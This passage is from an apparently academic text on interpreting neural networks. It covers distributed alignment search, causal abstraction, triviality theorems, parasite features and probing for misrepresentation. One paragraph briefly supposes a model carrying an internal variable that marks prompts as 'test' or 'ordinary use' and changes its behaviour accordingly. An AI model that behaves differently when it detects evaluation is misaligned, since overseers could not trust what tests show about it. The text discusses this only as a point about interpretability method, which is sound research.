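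With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm outputs "true" if we swap the variable for the first input. If we swap h₁, the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and outputs "false". The outputs differ because the hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the network also outputs "true". It keeps the two inputs separate, but along directions that do not line up with its neurons.

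Distributed alignment search looks for such directions by training a rotation:

1. The investigator chooses an algorithm, a variable in it, a layer of the trained network and a number of dimensions to reserve for the variable.
2. The network processes a base input and a source input, and the investigator records the chosen layer's activations for each.
3. A rotation matrix R converts both sets of activations to new coordinates. The source's values replace the base's in the reserved coordinates, and the inverse of R converts the result back.
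4. The network continues from this altered state to an output.
5. The algorithm undergoes the same swap. Its output is the target, or counterfactual label.
6. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's output closer to the target. The network and the algorithm do not change.

For example, let the base be (A, A, B, C) and the source (D, E, F, F), and let the variable be whether the two items in the second pair are the same. The correct answer to each input by itself is "no match". But the items are the same in the base's first pair and in the source's second pair, so the target after the swap is "match". The network cannot reach this target by reproducing its answer to either input.

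Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the same-or-different task and searched it for three sets of variables, each from an algorithm that solves the task perfectly. The table gives the best accuracy they found in the first layer. Guessing would give about 0.50.

| Variables in the algorithm | Trained rotation | Search over groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is the same | 1.00 | 0.60 |
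| Whether the first pair is the same | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 |

These scores come from the data used to train the rotations, so they are weaker evidence about new inputs. But the training had a target in every case and still found no direction for the identity of the first object.

A second experiment shows that even a perfect score can be misleading. The team trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when only one word differs. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "A man is talking to someone in a taxi". Their algorithm had one variable for whether the first of the differing words entails the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. Distributed alignment search matched this algorithm to the network with 100 per cent accuracy.

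Geiger, Wu and colleagues then searched inside the directions they had matched to entailment and found that these split into directions for the identities of the individual words, with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy. They concluded that this part of the network stores the two words and not the relation between them. In the same-or-different network, a similar search inside the directions for the first pair did not find the identity of the first object. Like adding ripe green apples to the ripeness experiment, searching inside the matched directions separates two descriptions that had both fitted the results.

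### What the investigator supplies

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the investigator first proposes what the network computes and then looks for where it computes it. The investigator brings more to the experiment than this proposal.

| What the investigator supplies | In the same-or-different experiment | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
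| The algorithm | Compare within pairs, then compare the results | Low accuracy, or a rival that explains the same states better |
| The readings of the inputs | Each vector stands for an object | Low accuracy, if a wrong reading changes the targets |
| The reading of the output | The higher of two scores is the network's answer | Low accuracy, if a wrong reading changes the answers |
| The counterfactual labels | The algorithm's output after each swap | Nothing separate, since they follow from the algorithm and the readings |
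| The class of alignment maps | Rotations of one layer, with a set number of reserved dimensions | High accuracy on a network that cannot do the task |

The counterfactual labels look the most suspicious, because they train the search to find a place where the hypothesis is true. This would be circular if the search could always succeed, but it often fails when the investigator allows only rotations, as it did for the first object's identity. Avoiding circularity depends on that restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

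Failed swaps can also help correct the algorithm. Li, Tan and colleagues (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026) trained the language model GPT-2 to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is a simple comparison between parts of the input. They deliberately began with an inadequate hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. At one early point in the network, this variable had an accuracy of about 0.78.

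Li and colleagues then sorted the inputs into groups within which swaps nearly always worked. In one group, o₁ and o₂ were never both true, so the answer depended only on o₃. In the other, they were always both true. This suggested that the hypothesis needed a variable for "o₁ and o₂", and when they added one, they found a near-perfect match for it elsewhere in the network. Repeating the procedure pointed to o₁ as the next missing variable. They had not included these intermediate steps in their first hypothesis, but they could name the missing variables only because they already described the inputs in terms of o₁, o₂ and o₃.

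Researchers now also use distributed alignment search on much larger models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclical concepts. A researcher might well have guessed that the model used arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.

Only the interpretations of the inputs and outputs in the table specify what anything stands for. The labels depend on these interpretations, so if the experiment presupposes content, it does so in interpreting the inputs and outputs.

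### Faces, arrows and a reversed code

Suppose x₃ and x₄ in the hand-built network are 1 for a smiling face and 0 for a frowning one. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that the content of the structure matching B₂ would then be something like "those two faces have the same expression".

Now suppose that 1 stands for an arrow pointing up and 0 for an arrow pointing down. The base (1, 1, 1, 0) still gives 0.01, the swap still gives 0, and the network still agrees with the algorithm on all 256 swaps. But the content of h₃ and h₄ is now that the third and fourth arrows point the same way. The experiment shows that these units register whether x₃ equals x₄, but it can't show what x₃ and x₄ stand for.

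A less natural code can reverse the content. Let x₃ be 1 for a smile, as before, but let x₄ be 0 for a smile, and let a positive output mean "match". The input (1, 1, 1, 0) now represents two identical shapes and two smiling faces, and the output of 0.01 correctly means "match". After the swap, x₃ equals x₄, so the faces have different expressions, and the output of 0 correctly means "no match". The network still solves the task perfectly, and the same algorithm still passes every interchange test. But the state h₃ = h₄ = 0, which meant "same expression" under the earlier code, now means "different expressions".

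If we reversed the code for x₄ alone and kept the same reading of the output, every answer would be wrong. A network's good performance on its task therefore rules out some combinations of readings, but more than one combination can remain.

Geiger, Harding and Icard use arrows for a different purpose. They imagine a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces and then sees shapes and arrows. If the child succeeds, this supports the claim that the internal state represents sameness in general. If the child fails, the state represents at best sameness within a limited domain. Unlike giving the same numbers a new description, this is a test, because the child receives new stimuli and may get them wrong.

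### A circle or a division of labour

To simplify the discussion, Geiger, Harding and Icard explicitly assume that "the relevant 'inputs' and 'outputs' are already associated with semantic content". They set aside how these "peripheral" structures get their content and ask only how the structures between them do. Geiger, Wu and colleagues similarly hold that we know immediately how to interpret inputs and outputs, because their interpretation follows from how people train and use the network.

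We can apply the test that separated the circular theories of content from the others by deleting every mention of what the internal state represents. In the hand-built network, we still have a reason to read the inputs as we do. Someone entered 1 for x₃ because the picture showed a smile, and this fact does not depend on anything about h₃ or h₄. The content of the inputs helps to settle the content of the internal state, but not the reverse, so the reasoning is not viciously circular.

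The division also shows which part of the result is a discovery. In "the two faces have the same expression", the investigator supplied the faces and their expressions, and the experiment found that the units store whether the expressions are the same. It could have found instead that the units store the two expressions separately, as BERT stored its two words.

Matching internal states to an algorithm gives weaker evidence about their content when that content is just one of the labels on the inputs. Suppose a researcher labels some prompts "test" and others "ordinary use", and proposes an algorithm in which one internal variable copies the label and affects the model's behaviour. Distributed alignment search might find a direction in which every swap changes the behaviour as the algorithm predicts. This would be a real finding, since there might have been no such direction. But the word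 "test" would come entirely from the researcher's labels. If all the test prompts were multiple-choice questions, the label "multiple choice" would produce the same targets and the same score, so the researcher would still have to vary the format separately, as Devbunova did.

Animals and children present another difficulty, because nobody types in their inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that a child's perception already produces an internal registration of a diamond or a smiling face. But that registration is also a vehicle with content. We can ask whether it represents a smile or only an upturned curve, just as philosophers ask whether a frog's perceptual state represents a fly or a small dark moving thing. The determination question therefore arises again for this earlier perceptual state, and we need some other theory to answer it.

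That theory can assign content to perceptual states first if they get their content from what normally causes them, because later processing then doesn't affect it. On Millikan's view, however, the content of a signal depends on the mechanisms that respond to it, so the content of the child's perceptual states would depend partly on the later states whose content they were supposed to help explain. A theorist could try to work out all the contents together, but the reversed code shows that more than one assignment may fit. Millikan could choose between them by appealing to the history of the mechanisms. Causal abstraction doesn't include that history, so the choice would have to come from outside it.

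None of this prevents an investigator who knows what the pictures show from using the method to answer the identification question.

### When the inputs are text

Text makes the assumption about inputs easier to defend in one respect. A researcher knows exactly which words a language model has received, and those words already have public meanings. In the entailment experiment, anyone can agree that a taxi is a car without looking inside BERT, so the targets depend on ordinary English and not on a theory of the network.

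But it is less clear whether the network's own states have those meanings. A state that matches the variable "the word is 'taxi'" might represent taxis or only the word, and both readings predict the same result for every swap.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) approach this through a thought experiment by Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no language has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. They can look up one string of characters and find others, but it seems they can never get from the characters to the things the words are about. If a model trained only on text is in the same position, its states have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

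One reply resembles the engineer's answer about the hand-built network. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's inputs are strings "with natural histories". People wrote "taxi" in part because there were taxis, and this connection may be enough for the model's words to refer to taxis as well. If so, the inputs have their content before any experiment begins and independently of the network's internal states, as the division of labour requires.

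*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that such accounts do not explain what kind of internal organisation lets this inherited reference guide a model's behaviour. Causal abstraction can help because it shows how a state that depends on a word affects the output. The two approaches need each other to some extent, because the word's history connects the input to taxis and interventions connect the input to what the model does.

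Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a system's states to refer to the world. They are optimistic that the states of some text-only models do refer, particularly in models trained further on human feedback, because they think this training gives the models the right causal and historical relations to the world.

Geiger, Harding and Icard's assumption also covers outputs, which are more difficult. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have no significance on their own. Whether "a bat is stuck in the window" concerns an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what the speaker intends. They argue that a language model, unlike a person who types the sentence, has no such intention, so its outputs have no meaning. If they are right, the assumption could hold for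 a model's inputs and fail for its outputs.

This objection need not undermine the experiment. A researcher can decide in advance to count the output "entails" as a positive answer, just as an output of 0 counts as "match" in the hand-built network, and the model needs no intentions for this to work. But the researcher's convention can't explain why a state has content of its own. For example, a researcher could swap internal states between sentences about bats in caves and sentences about cricket bats, and find a direction that controls whether the model continues with wings or with wickets. This would show that the model distinguishes the two uses of the word, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this and still deny that the model's output refers to either kind of bat.

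## Limiting the maps from internal states to variables

Searching a network for an algorithm is a test only if the search can fail, and that depends on which alignment maps the investigator allows. Philosophers faced this problem long before such searches existed, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to the 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The philosopher Shagrir notes that in 1992 John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him.

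Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's physical state changes slightly from moment to moment, so call four successive states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B and so has run the program. We could find a different program in the rock just by changing the definitions.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replied that Putnam's argument fails because implementing a program also requires satisfying its rules for states that it doesn't enter on a particular run. If the program would alternate between C and D when started in C, a rock that implements it must have states that would do the same. Relabelling four moments of the rock's history doesn't provide those states.

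Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* defends a weaker version of Putnam's argument that covers only a limited period of time. This version may matter for whether a machine has a mind, but Chalmers's requirement is the relevant one here, because an investigator who swaps a network's internal states wants to know what the network would do in circumstances that did not arise.

### A map for every algorithm

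Interchange interventions seem to meet this requirement, since they put a network into a state it would not otherwise have been in and check what follows. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a theorem by Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. The theorem applies to any network and any algorithm for the same task if five conditions hold:

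1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always put a layer into different states (input-injectivity).
3. For every possible answer, each layer has some state that leads to it (output-surjectivity).
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

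Under these conditions, some alignment map gives an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

The hand-built "same or different" network does not meet the second condition, because its first two units are in the same state for (1, 1) and (0, 0). But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet it when their weights are random. They also examined small trained networks and found no two inputs that shared a state.

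To see how the proof works, suppose a network has 16 possible inputs, and one of its layers is in a different state for each input. We number these states from 1 to 16 and choose a map that gives state n the new coordinates (n, n). We then assign the first coordinate to one of the algorithm's variables. We can read the variable's value from this coordinate, because n identifies the input and the input determines the value.

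Now we take input 3 as the base and input 7 as the source, and swap the first coordinate, which gives (7, 3). No input produces this pair, because the two coordinates of a normal state are always equal, so we can choose which network state it stands for. We work out the algorithm's answer after this swap and let (7, 3) stand for an unused network state that leads to the same answer. After we do this for all 240 mixed pairs, the network's answer matches the algorithm's after every swap. Output-surjectivity guarantees that suitable states exist, and because activations can take any real value, there are enough for each pair to have its own.

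The network contributes to this success only by keeping the inputs distinct and being able to produce each answer. The map determines which answer follows each swap, and we built the map by consulting the algorithm. The circularity is therefore vicious, because the test cannot fail.

Requiring each variable to have its own place in the network does not solve the problem. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction, a stricter form of causal abstraction, adds this information by assigning each variable a separate block of units. But after we invent new coordinates, our map also gives each variable a separate one.

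### Experiments on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared maps based on groups of individual neurons, rotations, and a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations in complicated ways but always undo the change.

In a network trained on the "same or different" task, rotations found the variables for the two pairs less accurately in the third layer than in earlier ones. When the map was a reversible network instead, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. A researcher who used only rotations might have concluded that the third layer no longer stored these variables separately. But the most complex maps also scored over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

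Sutter and colleagues then studied indirect object identification, in which a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and outputs the other name. They looked for this variable in Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the reversible maps achieved 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of every size.

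Each comparison controls for a different explanation of a high score.

| Comparison | Result | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Language models with random weights | 100% with complex maps | Whether a high score requires anything the network has learned |
| "Same or different" networks with random weights | Over 80% with the most complex maps | The same, on a simpler task and network |
| Trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters | Complex maps still find the algorithm, though less accurately | Whether a high score requires the ability to do the task |
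| The 410-million-parameter model at different stages of training | Eight-layer maps are nearly perfect throughout, but simpler maps only later | Whether a map's success depends on what the network has learned so far |
| Test sentences with names that were absent when the map was trained | Low accuracy | Whether the map has memorised particular names |

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the random networks. These networks still preserve information about their inputs, and a flexible enough map can learn the remaining computation.

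The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. Later in training, reversible maps with only one or two layers reached perfect accuracy. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly with the model's own. This is some reason to trust rotations more, but they sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

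In one case, even the complex maps did no better than guessing. They found the identity of the first object in the "same or different" network only about half the time. Further experiments suggested that the network did store this information, so the team attributed the failure to the maps not being powerful enough. A failed search is therefore evidence only that the network does not store the information in a form that the kind of map used can find.

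### What linearity assumes

If researchers allow any map, the test cannot fail. Allowing only rotations or other linear maps makes failure possible, but researchers will then miss any variable that the network stores in another way. Sutter and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma.

Some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols encode a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. Two occurrences of the same symbol then lie along the same line, so no rotation separates them. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. But most searches in such models have used linear maps, which can find only linear variables, so the lack of known cases is limited evidence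 for linearity.

Linearity is the assumption that a network stores each variable along one or more directions in activation space. It is an assumption about vehicles rather than content because it does not specify what any direction represents. A rotation can pick out a direction for sameness as easily as one for the identity of a word. The next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of activations, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. This is a reason to prefer linear maps whatever the directions represent.

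A researcher's belief about the content could still influence the choice of map. For example, a researcher who expects to find a variable for "the faces have the same expression" might fail to find it with rotations, then try increasingly flexible maps until it appears. To prevent this, the researcher can choose the type of map in advance and use the same type for rival algorithms and for a copy of the network with random weights.

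Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is reason to think that the network stores the variables of interest linearly. Such a reason can draw on facts about the variable without assuming that a particular internal state represents it. For example, a researcher might look for a circular arrangement of the days of the week because the days repeat, and researchers have found that language models do arrange them in a circle.

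### Spurious connections in linear maps

A linear map can also create a connection that the network does not have. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, introduce the problem with a thought experiment about grammar, which we can simplify as follows. A network makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. One coordinate of its internal state, v, controls the verb, which is singular if v is negative and plural if v is positive. Another coordinate, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, but has no effect on the output. All the test sentences have singular subjects, and v is −1 for each of them. Now consider the linear map

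u = g, w = v − 2g,

which we can undo with

g = u, v = w + 2u.

For "The man next to the counter", g and v are both −1, so u is −1 and w is 1. For "The woman next to the counter", u is 1. If we substitute that value into the first sentence and convert back, v becomes 1 + 2 = 3, and the network continues with "are". If the source is another sentence about a man, v stays at −1 and the verb stays singular. The connection between g and v exists only in the map, but these results make it look as though the network has a variable for gender that controls the number of the verb.

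Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a linear map can combine them this way whenever a network has two such directions and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

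They also found parasites in real language models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such a map made the subject's gender control the number of the verb, even in sentences outside the map's training data. Nobody would seriously propose this algorithm, but their second case was more plausible. An interpretability benchmark had suggested that a model adding two-digit numbers has a variable for whether to carry a one. Rotations alone could not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the more flexible map could. Copying its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

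Two checks suggested that the model did not use this variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the internal state around the two dimensions that the map had found and recorded how the output changed. In a genuine case, where the subject's number controls the verb, singular sentences lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural sentences lay in the plural region. Sums that needed a carry were also separate from those that didn't, but along a different direction from the one that changed the answer. The team then removed both dimensions, and the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They acknowledge that models can compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is not conclusive.

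Neither check requires a view about what the two dimensions represent. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also use the criterion that a competent model should process conceptually unrelated features, such as gender and verb number, separately. This criterion is less neutral because it relies on what researchers expect a model to have learned. If a model had learned a strange connection between gender and number, the criterion could lead them to dismiss it.

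*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) states that its own measure does not prevent artificial maps from passing. It suggests three limits that might exclude some of them: assigning variables to separate groups of units, penalising maps that hide a causal influence, and intervening on several variables at once.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which compares the circuits of different networks, defines representations using linear maps that never lengthen a vector. A similar limit would exclude the gender map, because its inverse turns (1, 0) into the longer vector (1, 2). But rotations never lengthen vectors either, so the result about rotations implies that some parasites would remain. All these limits, like linearity, concern vehicles and their causal relations, not content.

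### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the theorem differently. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map matches to it, because each map provides a way of controlling the network. But they deny that all these algorithms explain the network's behaviour equally well. A good explanation should help us predict what the network will do with untried inputs, and a map that does not reflect how the network works is unlikely to do so. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on new names, which supports this view.

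*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether internal variables can predict when a model will be right. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. The algorithm has one variable for whether the price is above the lower limit and another for whether it is below the upper limit. Huang and colleagues used rotations to find these variables with prices in dollars, then changed the currency, which reduced the model's accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent.

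To predict whether the model would answer a new prompt correctly, they copied the value of a variable from that prompt into several familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the algorithm predicted, this suggested that the model had computed the variable properly for the new prompt and would answer it correctly. They call this method counterfactual simulation.

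They scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the new currency, counterfactual simulation scored 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence in its answer. When they changed the language of the names in the indirect object task, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 and confidence scored 0.77. Across the five tasks, counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten kinds of change.

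This is good evidence that variables found with a restricted map can reveal something about a model's behaviour beyond the original prompts. Huang and colleagues used only rotations, so it does not show that more flexible maps would have done worse. They also found that some variables in early layers had high interchange-intervention accuracy but predicted correct answers poorly. They suggest that when two candidate locations for a variable have similar accuracy, the one that predicts better is preferable.

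Prediction could also help detect parasites that pass interchange tests on new sentences. The gender algorithm predicts that Pythia-1B will write "The woman next to the counter are", but a model that is good at number agreement will not write this. The carry algorithm is harder to rule out, because it gives the right answer to every sum. But if the model uses the carry variable, some of its wrong answers should occur when the variable has the wrong value. A parasite would have no such connection with the model's mistakes.

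### What counts as the same task

To test a map on new inputs, researchers have to decide which inputs belong to the same task. Huang and colleagues changed only details they considered irrelevant, such as the currency, the wording and the spelling. Replacing dollars with lira makes no difference if the task is to compare numbers, but it would matter if the task were to decide whether someone could afford an item.

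The experiments therefore still presuppose content, but as an interpretation of the prompts and answers rather than of the internal state. Causal abstraction already relied on such an interpretation. The predictions can still fail, because anyone can check whether 7 lies between 5 and 10 without knowing how the model makes the comparison.

Researchers could still repeat Sofia's mistake by using the supposed content of the internal state to decide which inputs to count. For instance, if swaps stop working when the prices are in lira, a researcher might say that the direction represents only dollar prices, so the lira prompts belong to a different task. Narrowing the claim this way is legitimate, but the researcher then has to test the narrower claim on new dollar prompts.

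Huang and colleagues chose changes that noticeably reduced the model's accuracy. They could measure the drop from the model's answers alone, so they did not need to know whether a change would suit their map.

### Several explanations of one network

Even a strict limit on maps can leave several algorithms that fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. One algorithm could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check whether only the first is true. Another could compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true.

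The team tested two algorithms on a network with two hidden layers of three units each. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They matched variables only to groups of individual neurons and did not use rotations. When they trained networks of different sizes, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 with two units per layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

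Méloux and colleagues count two matches as incompatible even if they involve the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This seems too strict, since a network could store the same variable in two places. It could also carry out two algorithms at once, which Shagrir argues is possible on the available theories of implementation. The conflict is more serious when two algorithms assign different contents to the same vehicle, for instance if a unit represents "A or B" under one algorithm and "A but not B" under the other.

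Tiny networks with four possible inputs may exaggerate the problem. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. But the problem remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where they found 3,209 different circuits in the last few layers that perfectly reproduced those layers' behaviour.

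Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a network. The choice between them matters to someone who wants to know what a unit represents. Picking the simplest explanation would avoid relying on content, but they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. A researcher who tests only one algorithm and finds a perfect match has still run a test that could have failed. But the match does not justify saying that a unit represents "A or B" if an untested algorithm would fit equally well and give the unit a different content.

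## Showing that a state is used and that it can be wrong

An algorithm that fits a network shows what its internal states do, but a state with content must also be able to be wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property of the input:

1. **Information:** The pattern carries information about the property.
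2. **Use:** The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** The pattern can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding presents these as building blocks that many philosophical theories share, not as a complete definition. In one of her examples, the language model BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher has to find a state that carries information about parts of speech, show that BERT uses that state, and show that the state misrepresented "waltzes".

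### Probing, ablating and correcting

The researcher starts by labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, and trains a probe to predict the labels from BERT's activations. On new sentences, the probe's average loss (its penalty for giving the correct label a low probability) can't be expected to fall below the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The activations therefore carry at least

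H(label) − average loss

bits of information about the label. If the words are half nouns and half verbs, H(label) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

The network might not use this information, so the next step is ablation. The researcher alters the activations to remove the information and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the information, and a change that stops one probe from detecting it may leave it in a form those layers can still use. Harding therefore requires the change to make every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers less certain. In practice, researchers can only train several such probes and check them all.

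The change should also leave other information intact, which the researcher can check with probes for other properties. Iterative null space projection, a common technique, doesn't guarantee this. It trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe relies on, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats. This can damage information about other properties that lies along the same directions, and a non-linear probe may still recover the original property.

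The output must also get worse in a way that fits the hypothesis. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about whether the subject is singular makes "is" and "are" equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the removal instead makes the model choose "was" 99 per cent of the time and "were" 1 per cent, its predictions may be worse, but it still matches the verb to a singular subject.

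To test for misrepresentation, the researcher alters the activations to shift the probes' outputs towards the true label, which for "waltzes" is "noun". If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original state misrepresented the word. If nothing changes, the researcher's explanation fails for that state.

An interchange intervention is a poor substitute for this test, because copying in the state from another sentence corrects the error only if that state is accurate. Harding points out that the researcher would already have to know that it is accurate. Probes have a milder form of the same weakness. If a network went into one state for nearly every noun, a probe would learn to classify that state as "noun", whatever it represented. Probing can therefore detect occasional errors but not an error that the network makes every time.

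### Whether the label names the right property

The test isn't circular, because the investigator's labels used to train the probe come from ordinary grammar, and the ablation could still have no effect. But the label may name a property that only accompanies the one the network uses. In most short sentences, for instance, the verb's subject is also the noun nearest to it, so a probe trained to detect whether the subject is singular or plural may instead be detecting whether the nearest noun is.

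One popular safeguard, the control task, tests whether a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. Researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe on these labels. If the probe succeeds, its success with the real labels means little. But a probe that does well only on the real labels could still be reading the nearest noun.

A better control uses inputs in which the two properties vary independently, as Harding suggests. The researcher could use sentences beginning "The man with the child", "The man with the children", "The men with the child" and "The men with the children". The researcher would remove information about the subject's number while preserving information about the nearest noun's number, and then do the reverse. If the model uses the subject's number to choose the verb, only the first removal should make its choice between "is" and "are" unreliable. Using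 only "The man with the children" and "The men with the child" would not work, because in those the subject is singular exactly when the nearest noun is plural.

Harding accepts that when a researcher can't separate two properties, there may be no fact about which of them the state represents. She also suggests that if an ablation changes the output in an unexpected way, it has probably disturbed some other property. That suggestion is reasonable, but to avoid repeating Sofia's mistake, the researcher should decide in advance which sentences the ablation should affect, and use the other probes to check whether it disturbed other properties.

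### An algorithm that copies the mistake

These controls can show that BERT's state carries information about parts of speech and that BERT uses it, but not that the state is supposed to be about parts of speech, which is what makes its response to "waltzes" an error. Someone could say that the state represents "verb, or noun that looks like a verb", in which case its response to "waltzes" was correct.

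The same problem arises for causal abstraction, as Geiger, Harding and Icard explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Suppose a network performs the "same or different" task with 100 shapes and makes only one kind of mistake. When the second pair is a square followed by a rhombus, the network enters the state it normally enters when the two shapes are the same. The original algorithm has a variable B₂ that is 1 when the shapes in the second pair are the same. If we swap the network state that corresponds to B₂ between inputs, the algorithm's prediction is wrong for one source pair in 10,000.

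A rival algorithm can reproduce the mistake. Its variable is 1 when the shapes are the same or when a square is followed by a rhombus, so it predicts the result of every swap. If the state has the content this algorithm gives it, the state is never wrong. We can say that the network misrepresents the square and the rhombus as the same only if we prefer the algorithm that fits less well.

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest several reasons for this preference. The original algorithm is simpler, and generally choosing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. The network may also belong to a larger system that treats the response as an error and tends to correct it. In that case, the original algorithm describes an ideal that the network is moving towards.

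Simplicity gives the right answer for the square and the rhombus, but not always. Suppose that, in the hand-built network with inputs of 0 and 1, the unit h₃ fails and always outputs 0. The network then treats the second pair as different only when x₃ is 0 and x₄ is 1.

| Second pair (x₃, x₄) | Are they the same? | How the damaged network treats them | Is x₃ at least as large as x₄? |
|---|---|---|---|
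| (0, 0) | Yes | Same | Yes |
| (1, 1) | Yes | Same | Yes |
| (0, 1) | No | Different | No |
| (1, 0) | No | Same | Yes |

The original algorithm correctly predicts 192 of the 256 swaps of the second pair. A rival algorithm that tests whether x₃ is at least as large as x₄ predicts all 256 and is hardly more complicated. Yet an engineer who knew what the network was for would say that the network was broken and making mistakes, so this judgement must rest on something other than simplicity.

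The original algorithm doesn't predict the network's behaviour better either, at least while the network stays the same. In the example with 100 shapes, the two algorithms disagree only about the square and the rhombus, and the rival's predictions for those are correct. Preferring simple algorithms makes sense when a researcher has seen only a few inputs and might mistake noise for a rule, but here the exception is real. Geiger, Harding and Icard also want explanations to predict what a system will do after further learning. The original algorithm does this better if more training would remove the exception, but then its advantage comes from the tendency towards correction.

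Correction is therefore the strongest of these reasons. It also avoids circularity, because we can test whether a system changes after a certain response without assuming what its internal state represents.

Some methods let researchers handle exceptions without deciding whether they are mistakes. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies different algorithms to different inputs, and allows the algorithm for some inputs to have no internal variables. Such an algorithm fits trivially, so the paper measures the strength of a hypothesis by how many inputs it explains using internal variables, at a given level of accuracy. In experiments with GPT-2 on arithmetic and logic, the combined algorithms explained more inputs than single ones at every level of accuracy. With this approach, a researcher could leave the square and the rhombus unexplained.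 Li and colleagues would instead use the failed swaps to look for a distinction missing from the hypothesis, which might lead them to the rival algorithm.

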